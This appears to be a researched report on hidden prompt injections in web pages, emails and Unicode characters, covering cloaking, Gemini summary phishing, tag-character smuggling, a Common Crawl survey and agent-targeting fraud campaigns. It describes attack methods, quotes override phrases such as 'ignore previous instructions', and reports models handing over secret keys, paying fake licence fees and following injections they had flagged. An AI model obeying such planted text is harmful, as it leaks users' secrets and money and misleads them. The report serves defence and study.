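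The second time, Atlas received the résumés as downloaded files rather than web pages, which might have affected the scores. But the other four applicants got the same scores both times, so Carter's altered résumé is the likely explanation. SPLX reports only one ranking for each condition. Carter's page contained no instruction, and Atlas had no obvious way to detect that it was scoring an altered version.

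Zychlinski tested a cloaked page that did contain a request. People who visited it got documentation for programmers. When the server recognised an agent, it sent a different page, with a request to prove the visitor's identity using a secret key stored on the user's computer. The request was in plain view, but people wouldn't notice it because the server never sent them that page. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all working through the programming tool Cursor, handed over the key. This was a single scenario with models that are now more than a year old, and Zychlinski doesn't say how many times each one ran.

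Zychlinski suggests that agents could vary their technical characteristics to look like human visitors. That would make cloaking harder, but it would also thwart site owners who have good reasons to detect bots.

### A false warning in Gemini's summaries

Hidden salt can mislead a language model much as it misleads older filters. Cisco Talos gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the HTML of a phishing email that urged people to keep their password. The model correctly labelled the email's purpose "Request Action". After the researchers added invisible text, the model changed the label to "Schedule Meeting".

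Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, described an attack that had been reported to 0DIN, a programme run by the browser maker Mozilla that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems. The attacker sends an email containing an instruction in white or zero-size letters. The recipient sees nothing odd and clicks "Summarize this email". Gemini, Google's assistant, receives the hidden text with the rest of the email and ends its summary with a warning that the recipient's Gmail password has been stolen, along with a phone number to call.

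The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter has little to flag. The recipient might well distrust such a warning in an email from a stranger, but in the summary it appears to come from Google.

Figueroa says the trick worked partly because the attacker put the instruction inside a made-up administrator tag, which Gemini treated as a sign of higher priority. That is plausible, but Figueroa gives no results for the same instruction without the tag, so it is hard to know how much the tag helped. In *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*, a Startup Daily journalist also got the trick to work and was able to make the summary include links to active phishing sites.

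Google said it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). It also said it had not seen anyone use the trick in a real attack, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*. Figueroa recommended removing invisible text before it reaches the model, and checking finished summaries for phone numbers and urgent security warnings.

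### Messages for the model that checks the page

Some security systems now use language models to detect phishing pages. The phisher writes the page and so controls most of the evidence available to the model. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested how much a phisher could gain by adding a message addressed to the model.

The researchers built fake login pages for ten well-known brands, including Amazon, Google and WhatsApp. They wrote 25 messages and put each one in eight places on each brand's page, which made 2,000 pages. Some places were invisible to people, such as HTML comments and the page's metadata. Others were visible but easy to overlook, such as tiny text in the footer. The four models received the HTML, a screenshot and the web address, which was a string of random letters ending in ".com". Without the added messages, all four identified every page as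 phishing.

The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the model failed to return a valid verdict of phishing, so refusals and unusable answers also counted. One message told the model to answer as a police dog, with different barks for phishing and harmless pages. A model that follows this instruction may have recognised the fraud, but software that accepts only "true" or "false" can't process its answer. In several cases the model's written explanation still mentioned signs of phishing.

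The team compared a basic prompt, a detailed prompt that told the model what to inspect, and their own defence, InjectDefuser. InjectDefuser marks the start and end of the untrusted page with codes an attacker can't predict, and tells the model to ignore any instructions or excuses inside. It can also supply a list of the brand's real domains, and it checks that the model's answer has the right form.

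| Model | Attack success, basic prompt | Attack success, detailed prompt | Attack success, InjectDefuser | Harmless sites flagged, InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 25.2% |

The last column comes from a separate test on 250 ordinary websites. Gemma's improvement came with many more false alarms: it wrongly flagged a quarter of these sites, up from 6.5% with the basic prompt. GPT-5 became much harder to manipulate and wrongly flagged barely more sites than before. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and all four models are well behind the current ones.

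The attacks also worked on real phishing pages. Koide and colleagues took 25 that the models had correctly identified and added nine combinations of message and placement to each. GPT-5 failed on 52.0% of these pages with the basic prompt and on 8.9% with InjectDefuser, both higher rates than on the pages the researchers had built. With InjectDefuser, the other three models failed less often than on the built pages, but still between 20.4% and 48.0% of the time.

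Koide and colleagues searched for phishers who were already doing this and found no clear case. They didn't test whether people would notice the faintly visible messages.

### False descriptions and orders

An older filter has very few possible outputs. Hidden text could get an email into the inbox or move a page up the rankings, but it could not have made Microsoft's 2018 filter show the recipient a message recommending a phone number. Gemini could produce that message because it generates free text, so the attacker could ask for the sentence they wanted. The attacker also needed to know less about the software. Salting an email requires guessing which words the filter looks for, while an attacker instructing a model only has to describe what it should do.

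Yet the most effective messages in Koide and colleagues' experiment were false descriptions rather than orders, such as a claim that the page was part of a university's security training. With the basic prompt, these messages succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% of the time against Grok 4 Fast. The keyword spammers also misdescribed a page, and the search engine relied on the false description. Carter's inflated résumé worked the same way.

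False descriptions are hard to defend against. A developer can train a model never to follow instructions on a web page, but a model that checks or summarises pages has to use their content as evidence. It needs a reason to doubt a particular claim, and one could be that the text is hidden. The models in this experiment could have noticed hidden text because they received a screenshot as well as the HTML, but hidden messages still generally succeeded more often than visible ones. Google's patent describes software that compares the HTML with the displayed page and gives hidden text less weight, whereas these models had to make the comparison themselves.

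Discarding invisible text would have removed many of the messages, but not all. In another test, Koide and colleagues left the pages unchanged and put short messages in the web address, for example by including the words "security training", which would have been visible in the browser's address bar. With the basic prompt, this succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5 and 33.5% against Grok 4 Fast.

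## Unicode characters that display nothing

The hidden text on Saxton's page and in the Gemini emails was made of ordinary letters that style rules hid. Some Unicode characters are invisible without a style rule, because computers are supposed to display nothing for them. A program that strips the styles from a page can leave these characters in place, and they usually survive copying and pasting. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, sent an invisible message through common programs. It came through intact in Word, Google Docs, Gmail, Outlook and Slack, but not in posts on X.

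### Code points, fonts and tokens

Nearly all text on the web follows the Unicode standard, which gives each character a number called its code point. To display text, a computer looks up the characters, applies any that control the layout, and draws the rest using shapes from a font, though some characters are designed to have no shape.

Zero-width characters mostly change how neighbouring characters display. The zero-width joiner links two characters, and the zero-width non-joiner keeps apart two letters that would otherwise merge. An attacker can use zero-width characters to split a word, or to encode a message in binary with one character as 0 and another as 1.

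Tag characters are invisible copies of the ordinary keyboard characters. Unicode's designers intended them to mark the language of a text, a use that is now largely obsolete. Hiding a message with them takes one tag character per letter, compared with eight zero-width characters in the binary code. Security researchers call this method ASCII smuggling, after the old name for the basic keyboard characters.

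Direction controls exist because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, and a writer may need to quote English in an Arabic sentence. These controls can also make a computer display characters in a different order from how it stores them.

A tokenizer doesn't use a font, so an invisible character is input like any other. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, give the example of the word "funding" with a tag character after the third letter. A person still reads "funding", but a tokenizer may produce "fun", something unfamiliar, and "ding", unless other software removes the tag character first. The model's training data probably contains "funding" many thousands of times and the broken version rarely, if ever.

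### Program code in a false order

*Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) showed how direction controls could deceive people who review program code. A compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, generally reads characters in their stored order, while the reviewer sees them in their displayed order. Most compilers reject stray control characters in the code itself but accept them inside comments and quoted text, so the attacker puts the controls there and arranges the line to look like valid code in either order.

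In one example, the code appears to take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100, but a command that looks like part of a programmer's comment makes the code stop early, so the balance stays at 100. In another, the code appears to check whether the user is an administrator, but the check is inside a comment and never runs.

Boucher and Anderson wrote working examples in 12 programming languages. They tested popular code editors and websites in October 2021, and many, including Visual Studio Code and GitHub, displayed the false order. There were sometimes clues, such as odd colouring or a jumping cursor, but the researchers expected most developers to miss them.

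Boucher and Anderson proposed that compilers reject any direction control that is still in force when a comment or quotation ends. This would let programmers go on writing comments in Arabic or Hebrew. Some people objected that catching such tricks wasn't a compiler's job, but the makers of several compilers and editors added defences after the pair warned them. Attackers have continued to use invisible characters in code. According to the blog Hive Security, a campaign called Glassworm used them in more than 150 GitHub repositories in 2025 and 2026.

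The problem has become more pressing with AI coding agents, which often ask a person to approve a command before they run it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that the person may approve a different command from the one on the screen. Human approval is a common safeguard against injected instructions, but it can fail here because the person sees the wrong text.

### Damage without a message

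In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used similar tricks on the language software of the time. They stored the account number as 4321 after a direction control character that reversed the digits on screen, so a person saw "Send money to account 1234". The French translation gave the account number as 4321.

A model that judged whether two sentences contradicted each other gave "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud" a contradiction score of 99.8%. Adding five zero-width spaces lowered the score to 0.3%. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but adding 250 invisible joiners to the query reduced that to none. Across the systems that Boucher and colleagues tested, a single hidden change could make the output significantly worse, and three could make most models useless.

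The zero-width characters in these experiments disrupted the software by breaking up patterns it normally recognized, much as the salt in the Wells Fargo email did. They did not spell out any words.

Phishers began using tag characters for the same purpose in 2026, after AI security research had made them well known. A Microsoft detector for hidden instructions to AI assistants in email flagged about 21,000 messages on February 8 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Nearly all the extra messages offered business loans and had tag characters in the middle of words like "funding". The messages kept coming for about three months, with a pause every weekend.

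The trick doesn't seem to have helped the phishers much, at least against Microsoft. Other checks, such as the sender's reputation, flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. Tag characters are also so rare in normal email that any filter that looks for them can easily spot a message that uses them.

### Trivia questions with a second answer inside

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether language models would decode an invisible message and obey it. CAPTCHAs are the puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines, and this one is reversed because only a machine could take it.

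Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid in each an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. The instruction was in either tag characters or the zero-width binary code. The developer's standing instructions to the model came in four versions:

- no mention of hidden text
- a note that certain code points were present and contained an instruction
- full rules for decoding them
- the same full rules, with a more aggressive hidden message that began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions

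Adding a version of each question with nothing hidden in it brought the total to 270 cases. Five models answered them several times, with and without a tool for running Python programs, producing 8,308 outputs. Graves counted a model as complying only if it gave the hidden answer and not the real one.

| Model | Complied without Python | Complied with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
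| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

These averages cover both encodings and all four sets of instructions, and the results behind them vary widely. Without Python or a hint, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With Python alone, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. With Python and a hint, it reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. The models that complied typically wrote a short program to turn the invisible characters back into letters, which is evidently hard for a model to do unaided.

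The encoding also mattered. With Python and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed 69% to 70% of the harmless-sounding instructions in zero-width characters but almost none in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all of those in tag characters and 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. Tag characters failed against OpenAI's models, but zero-width characters worked to some extent against both OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so the results only partly fit Graves's conclusion that each provider's models have their own weakness. Graves suspects that the companies' tokenizers treat the characters differently. Something may also have removed the tag characters before GPT-5.2 received them, which would explain why even Python and full decoding rules didn't help.

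Telling models to ignore their previous instructions made Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 less likely to comply, perhaps because their developers had trained them to distrust that phrase. Claude Sonnet 4 complied more often, at 59.6% compared with 43.7%. The decoding rules may account for this increase, because the message with that phrase always came with full rules, while the 43.7% figure seems to include cases without any hint.

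The highest figures come from tests in which the developer's instructions told the models how to decode the hidden text. As Graves acknowledges, an attacker who controls only a web page can't write those instructions. But the attacker can put a hint on the page. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* describes a 2025 attack on Amazon's coding assistant that became more reliable when a short visible phrase asked the assistant to decode what came next. A person could have seen the phrase, but not the instruction after it. Graves's 1.1% may therefore understate the risk, even for the models in the study, all of which now have successors.

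### Homework with an invisible request

Aiersilan and colleagues ran a newer test to help teachers catch students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the reply unread. Their tool adds a request to the assignment in tag characters, asking the model to begin with a reminder about academic honesty and end with a code phrase that the teacher can search for.

They tested each model 12 times, finishing by the end of July 2026, and assessed separately whether the tag characters reached the model and whether it followed the hidden instructions. Their ratings also draw on tests published by others.

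| What happened to the request | Models |
|---|---|
| Apparently never reached the model | Latest GPT-5 models, Llama 3, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Large and Medium |
| Reached the model, which never complied | Qwen2.5 (72B) |
| Reached the model, which complied less than half the time | DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, Mistral Codestral |
| Reached the model, which always complied | Claude 3 to 4, GPT-4 models, Gemini 1.5 to 3, Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 (235B) |

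The Claude result differs sharply from Graves's, where Claude models hardly ever obeyed tag characters without a hint or Python. The hidden requests may explain the difference. Graves's contradicted the user's question, while this one only added a few harmless lines to a normal answer. Aiersilan and colleagues also tested Claude through its ordinary chat interface, whereas Graves connected to the models directly.

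If a model's answer lacks the code phrase, the characters may have been lost before they reached it, as happened with Llama, or the model may have received them and not acted on them. Qwen2.5 received all of them but answered as if they weren't there, although its larger successor read and obeyed them. GPT-5.2 evidently received the characters of the zero-width code, but it needed a program to turn them into words. A model can therefore receive every token without understanding the text. Similarly, people looked straight at bankofthevvest.com and read the two v's as a w, but they mistook the letters for something familiar, whereas a model may not recognise the characters as language.

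In early August the researchers tested some newer models. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each complied in all six trials. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies showed no sign of the request. Claude Opus 5 didn't comply, but told the user that the message contained instructions in hidden characters and summarised them.

The researchers also found that a student could nearly always prevent this by adding a visible sentence telling the model to disregard any instructions in the pasted text. Asking the model to leave reminders and extra lines out of its answer worked only on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Grok 4.5 still followed the invisible request in five of six trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six, although this contradicted the student's visible request.

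In all these trials, the hidden request was in the user's own message, so it carried the user's role tag. Models may obey the same request less often when it comes from a web page.

### An invoice with a note for the assistant

Criminals have also tried tag characters on email assistants. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar of Sublime Security wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections the company had seen in real emails were meant to make security software classify a malicious message as safe. On October 22, Sublime observed a campaign that instead tried to get an assistant to take an action.

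*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the emails went mostly to financial controllers and appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of the recipient's company. They carried an invoice for around $88,000 from a cybersecurity company the criminals were impersonating. A fake chain of earlier replies made the message look like part of an ongoing conversation, and a 10% discount was about to expire.

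The email also contained an instruction, written in tag characters, for any AI agent reading it to forward the message and its PDF, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. The attackers didn't ask the agent to pay anyone. They seem to have hoped the invoice would enter the normal payment process, where it might look more credible coming from the controller's account than from a stranger.

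The attackers hid the instruction twice, by writing it in tag characters and putting those in a white, one-pixel element with no height or width, which was also marked as hidden from screen readers. The extra styling helps because some computers don't handle tag characters properly. Some readers of Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) reported seeing gibberish where they should have seen a blank. Using tag characters also meant that a filter searching the email's HTML for a phrase like "forward this email" wouldn't find it.

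Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent doesn't say how often each happened. The models that never mentioned the text may not have received it, or may have been unable to decode it.

### What a filter can safely remove

Deleting invisible characters before the model receives them would stop these attacks regardless of how the model behaves. This is fairly simple for tag characters, because a filter can remove all of them except those in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. Each of these emoji is a plain flag followed by invisible tag characters that identify the country, such as "gbwls" for Wales. Microsoft's first detector caught every message that contained a tag character, including harmless emails with these flags.

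Zero-width characters are much harder to filter because they have many ordinary uses. Several Indian scripts use joiners to control how letters combine, so removing them can change how a word looks. Many emoji are also made of simpler ones linked by joiners, and without the joiners a family emoji can appear as a row of separate people.

Graves therefore recommends that filters look for the patterns that hidden messages produce. The 12 characters of "Reply VIOLET" become 96 zero-width characters in a row, and it is hard to think of a legitimate reason for that. Such a filter wouldn't catch a single zero-width character splitting a word like "funding", because that can look just like a legitimate use.

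A spam filter can remove every zero-width character from a copy of an email, search the copy for suspicious words, and deliver the original unchanged. An assistant translating or editing a Hindi document can't work from such a copy as easily, because removing those characters can damage the text. Microsoft can also extract the text from a picture of an email, which leaves out anything that doesn't appear on the screen.

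AI companies disagree about whether to filter tag characters. Aiersilan and colleagues inferred that OpenAI now removes them from what users type into ChatGPT, but found that Claude, Grok and several others still received them. Google has said it doesn't consider them a security issue for Gemini.

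## Hidden instructions counted across 1.2 billion web addresses

Most of the hidden instructions described so far came from researchers testing a model, and security companies caught a few more in email. These cases don't show how often models encounter such text on ordinary websites. In spring 2026, Khodayari and colleagues searched a large archive of the web to estimate this, then gave 100 of the instructions they found to 13 language models to see which would obey.

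### Searching for known phrases

The archive was Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that researchers can search without visiting the sites. The team used about half of its October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

Their software searched for familiar phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and thousands of variants, 3,963 in all. The team added 3,346 saved responses from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers. Each of these responses already contained one of the phrases, so they provided more examples but couldn't be used to estimate how common injections are.

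A matching phrase can easily be harmless, for instance in an article about prompt injection. The researchers therefore checked matches within pages in several stages. They looked for recurring harmless types, labelled similar matches together, opened representative pages in a browser, and checked the rest one by one.

The team treated matches in HTTP headers differently. Servers send these lines ahead of the page, with details such as the file type and the date, and browsers don't display them. The team counted every header match as an injection because such a phrase is unlikely to appear there by accident. That is reasonable, but trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026), a detailed critique on a security blog, points out that the largest category therefore received the least checking.

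The final count was 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Only the Common Crawl part can be used to estimate a rate. It had 9,676 affected pages on 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. An agent fetching 20,000 random pages a day would reach an affected page about every six days. But real agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker can try to draw them to an affected page.

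The true number is higher. The search could miss instructions in other languages, in disguised wording or in images. It would also miss instructions that a site sends only to particular AI agents, and Common Crawl has little from sites that require a login.

Many of the 15,387 injections are near copies of each other, differing in details such as whether they mention a tiger or a unicorn. The researchers grouped them into 363 templates. Of these, 54 accounted for 95% of the injections, and one alone accounted for 3,504.

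### How much of it people could see

Just over half of the injections, 7,887, were in HTTP headers, usually one named X-AI. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements such as paragraphs, and 1,996 were in structured data, which site owners add to describe a page to search engines. There were 675 in comments and 221 in page metadata.

The large share in headers may be partly due to Censys and Shodan. According to trackr.live, server scans are likely to turn up many headers, and the study doesn't give separate figures for Common Crawl.

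The 10,779 injections (70%) in headers, comments, structured data and metadata were invisible because those parts don't appear on the rendered page. For the 4,608 in page elements, the researchers opened the live pages in Chrome in January 2026, waited 30 seconds for scripts to run, and checked whether a person could see the text. They classed 2,703 as hidden and 236 as visible. Another 1,583 had disappeared from their pages, and 86 were on pages that wouldn't load.

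Altogether, people couldn't see about 87% of the injections. The researchers counted ten ways of hiding text in page elements, and many injections used more than one:

| How the page hid the text | Injections |
|---|---|
| Colour too close to the background | 2,397 |
| Another element on top | 1,860 |
| Outside the visible part of the window | 1,802 |
| Extremely small letters | 1,358 |
| Element one pixel wide or high, or smaller | 851 |
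| display:none or visibility:hidden | 281 |
| Clipped or masked | 108 |
| Placed on a layer behind the page | 29 |
| Fully transparent | 20 |
| Moved far off-screen | 20 |

Some of these tests may have been too broad. The colour test counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the accessibility guidelines' minimum for ordinary text. Mid-grey letters on white fall below this but are still readable. The test for text outside the visible part of the window may also have counted text that a person could reach by scrolling.

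The 87% applies only to this collection, and others contain more visible text. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in its monitoring data that visible plain text made up 37.8% of the delivery methods it observed, according to trackr.live. Most injections on the web may well still be hidden.

Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility could help software detect injections. It could be one clue among several, but it would be a poor test by itself because nearly all the hidden text it flagged would be harmless. Folded menus and screen-reader labels are very common, while injections turned up on one page in 124,000.

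### Cabbages, copyright and job adverts

The researchers sorted the injections by apparent purpose. Some had more than one purpose, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce nonsense or endless text |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't reuse this page or train on it |
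| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale word in the reply |
| Override with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promote something | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend a product, source or job candidate |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 | Reveal secret keys or the developer's instructions |

The study classes disruption as offensive, but much of it looks like pranks or protest. One injection asks the model to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Another tells it to return random numbers, then says that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. This second injection is also a site owner's complaint about having their work copied.

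Requests that could do serious damage were much rarer. There were 157 requests to run a command, for example to delete a database. Only 48 requests promoted a job candidate, and all 542 requests to be cited as a source came from two hosts.

Employers also use injections against applicants. Some job adverts tell any AI assistant writing an application to begin with a phrase that reveals the use of AI. This may help explain why injections were relatively common on popular job sites, even though they were generally less common on popular websites.

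About 78% of the injections were in a site's own content rather than in users' comments or material on a shared platform. That suggests site owners wrote most of them, although trackr.live points out that a hacker or a third-party plugin can also put text there.

Google found a similar mix in April 2026 when it searched Common Crawl's monthly collections of two to three billion pages. It searched for phrases common in prompt injections, had Gemini judge whether each match fitted the rest of its page, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were educational material about prompt injection. The genuine injections included pranks, advice on summarising a page, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. One sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading because it kept producing text.

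Google also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Injections it classified as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Forcepoint, another security company, published examples from live websites the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. One gave agents that could make payments the full details of a PayPal transaction. As trackr.live notes, neither Forcepoint nor the press coverage showed that any agent had paid.

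### Orders in the headers

An instruction in an HTTP header reaches a model only if the software that fetches the page passes the headers on. Many tools don't, but some do in certain circumstances. For example, the common download program curl passes them on when an agent runs it with a particular option.

Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, reported a separate scan by the security company Signals Corps. The scan covered the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. It found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems, but nearly all of these headers just directed agents to another resource, such as a file describing the site. Only 30 sites sent injections, 22 of them as pranks.

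That seems hard to reconcile with Khodayari and colleagues' finding of header injections on roughly 1,640 hosts, but most of their affected hosts came from Censys and Shodan. In Common Crawl, they found injections of all kinds on only 285 hosts. A header called X-LLM appeared on 1,017 hosts, almost exactly once per host, so many of those hosts may have used the same server configuration.

The remaining eight sites weren't all harmless. *Шутки кончились, пошли эксплойты* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article on the scan, reports that two sites gave AI systems an invented score of 94% for a job candidate. Another instructed the model to send its name to an outside address. Researchers had also set a trap that told agents to download and run a program, and a criminal could copy the instruction and substitute a malicious program.

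Signals Corps also tested its own headers on Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, all running in Claude Code. With ordinary tasks, such as checking whether a site was online, the models received the instruction but didn't follow it. In nine other runs, the user told the models to follow any instructions from the site, and they followed the header in seven. Antipov notes that the company ran each combination of model and prompt only once, so the rate is very uncertain.

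This partly tests whether the models did what the user asked. A person who writes "follow the setup instructions on this site" has given the page some authority, probably without considering that its headers, which aren't visible on the page, might contain instructions too. Signals Corps recommends passing only the body of a page to the model by default, and rates the current threat from headers as low.

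### One hundred injections, 13 models

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models would obey the injections in their collection. They removed duplicates and picked 100 injections at random, each on a different page, then asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats. They read the answers from all 5,200 runs by hand.

Beautiful Soup produced the plain text. The HTML version kept the markup, and the raw response also included the headers. For the fourth format, the browser-control program Playwright produced a snapshot, a structured text version of the rendered page.

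| Page format | Model obeyed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models, with up to about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), followed injections most often, at 4.2% overall and 8.0% in plain text. The two models whose makers do not disclose their size, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed 0.6% overall and pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for small models.

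This could matter for systems that use a cheap model to summarise pages before a more capable one acts on them. The website trackr.live warns that in such a system the model most likely to follow hidden instructions is the one that reads the untrusted text first, and that the second model may trust the summary because it comes from inside the system. The experiment didn't test a chain of models, so this risk is plausible but unconfirmed.

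In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. In some it switched to German or adopted the style the page asked for, and in others it produced the requested output along with a warning about the page. A developer therefore can't assume that a model which reports an injection has ignored it. For example, an agent could warn the user about an instruction to send an email and still send the email.

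We should expect models to follow few of the hidden instructions in this task, because they were only writing summaries and couldn't have run a database command. The experiment also doesn't show whether an injection that changed a summary would have changed what an agent did with its tools.

### Why plain text did worst

Khodayari and colleagues think that plain text did worst because it lacks the markup that can show a model that an instruction is hidden.

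The failed runs complicate this comparison. Many HTML and raw responses were too long for some of the models to process. A model that produces no answer can't obey an injection, so the failures lower the measured rates for these formats. The researchers warn against treating the lower rates as evidence of resistance.

But the failures probably don't explain the whole difference. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses. For HTML to match plain text, models would have had to obey in about 14% of the failed runs, but even the small models obeyed only 8.0% of the time in plain text.

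A bigger problem is that the formats don't contain the same injections. HTML and the plain text from Beautiful Soup both leave out headers, and the plain text also leaves out comments and metadata. Snapshots come from the rendered page and may leave out text that the page doesn't display. The study doesn't report how many of the 100 injections remained in each format.

Models obeyed injections more often in plain text than in HTML, even though plain text probably contained fewer of them. Among injections that reached the models, the gap between the two formats may therefore be larger than the table shows. The low rate for snapshots might mean only that many injections were missing, so it is weak evidence that models noticed the hiding.

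Length could also explain some of the difference between HTML and plain text. One sentence in a short article may have more influence than the same sentence among thousands of lines of markup, even if the model never detects that the sentence is hidden. The models that were good at spotting injections also spotted a fair number in plain text, so they didn't always need the markup. The clues in HTML may help models spot injections, but this experiment can't show how much.

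### A three-dollar licence for a fake program

Attackers who want money have reason to make their hidden instructions convincing. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company found on live websites in 2026.

The first was a fake documentation site for a Python library. The attackers filled it with search terms so that an agent with a programming problem would find it. They wrote in hidden text that an error message meant the developer needed a $3 licence key, and explained how to pay by card or cryptocurrency. They put this text in the page's structured data and again in a block positioned thousands of pixels off-screen. Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency got a fake key. The attackers' account on GitHub, a site for sharing program code, had ten projects that linked to similar websites.

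Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

It isn't clear that the hidden text was responsible. The visible page offered the same ways to pay, because the attackers were also trying to cheat human programmers. Zscaler doesn't report a test with the hidden text removed, so some of the four models may have been deceived by the visible page. The agent also had instructions to operate independently, whereas a real developer might have required approval for purchases.

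There is also no evidence that a real agent has paid. SC Media reports that the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount requested on the site. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspects that the attackers kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments, at an address that combined DeBank's name with the ending ".auction". Hidden text told models to treat the site as the authoritative source for DeBank, rank it first in searches and avoid the word "Auction". The site's structured data also falsely listed DeBank's real domain as the publisher.

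Zscaler asked the same 26 models which addresses they would trust for DeBank. None accepted the fake site when they could compare it with the official one. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web pages but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake site.

These two models relied on the page's claims about itself because they had no independent record of the right address. People make a similar mistake when they judge a bank's website by its appearance. Giving the models the official site gave them an address to compare with the page's, like the domain stored in a password manager.

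### Have models outgrown hidden prompts?

Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection*, an article for search marketers, argues that models now treat hidden instructions as "regular words, not as orders to follow". It compares these instructions with the invisible keywords of early search spam. It credits the change to filters that recognise phrases like "ignore previous instructions" and to methods for marking outside content as less trustworthy. For example, one Microsoft service encodes a document before passing it to the model so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request.

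The article also reports a small test in which its author, Myriam Jessier, asked ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarize a web page with the hidden cabbage instruction, which Khodayari and colleagues list among their examples. Neither was affected. But the instruction is an absurd request that begins with one of the best-known phrases in prompt injection, and Jessier could not tell whether the hidden text had reached either model.

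The larger experiment partly supports the article. The stronger models rarely obeyed, which is unsurprising for injections found on the web. About 99% of those in the collection told the model to drop its existing task, usually in familiar words, so developers have an obvious pattern to train against. Many were also written for models from 2024 or before. Of the affected Common Crawl pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection in that copy.

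The researchers found these injections by searching for known phrases, so their experiment mainly tests the attacks that should be easiest for models to resist. Attacks designed to succeed work more often. Andrews cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude in the Chrome browser, where attacks worked 23.6% of the time without the company's safeguards and 11.2% with them. Both rates are far higher than the 0.6% for GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini, though they are now old.

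Gavish (2026) also says, in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, that indirect prompt injection isn't a technical problem you "solve" and then move on from.

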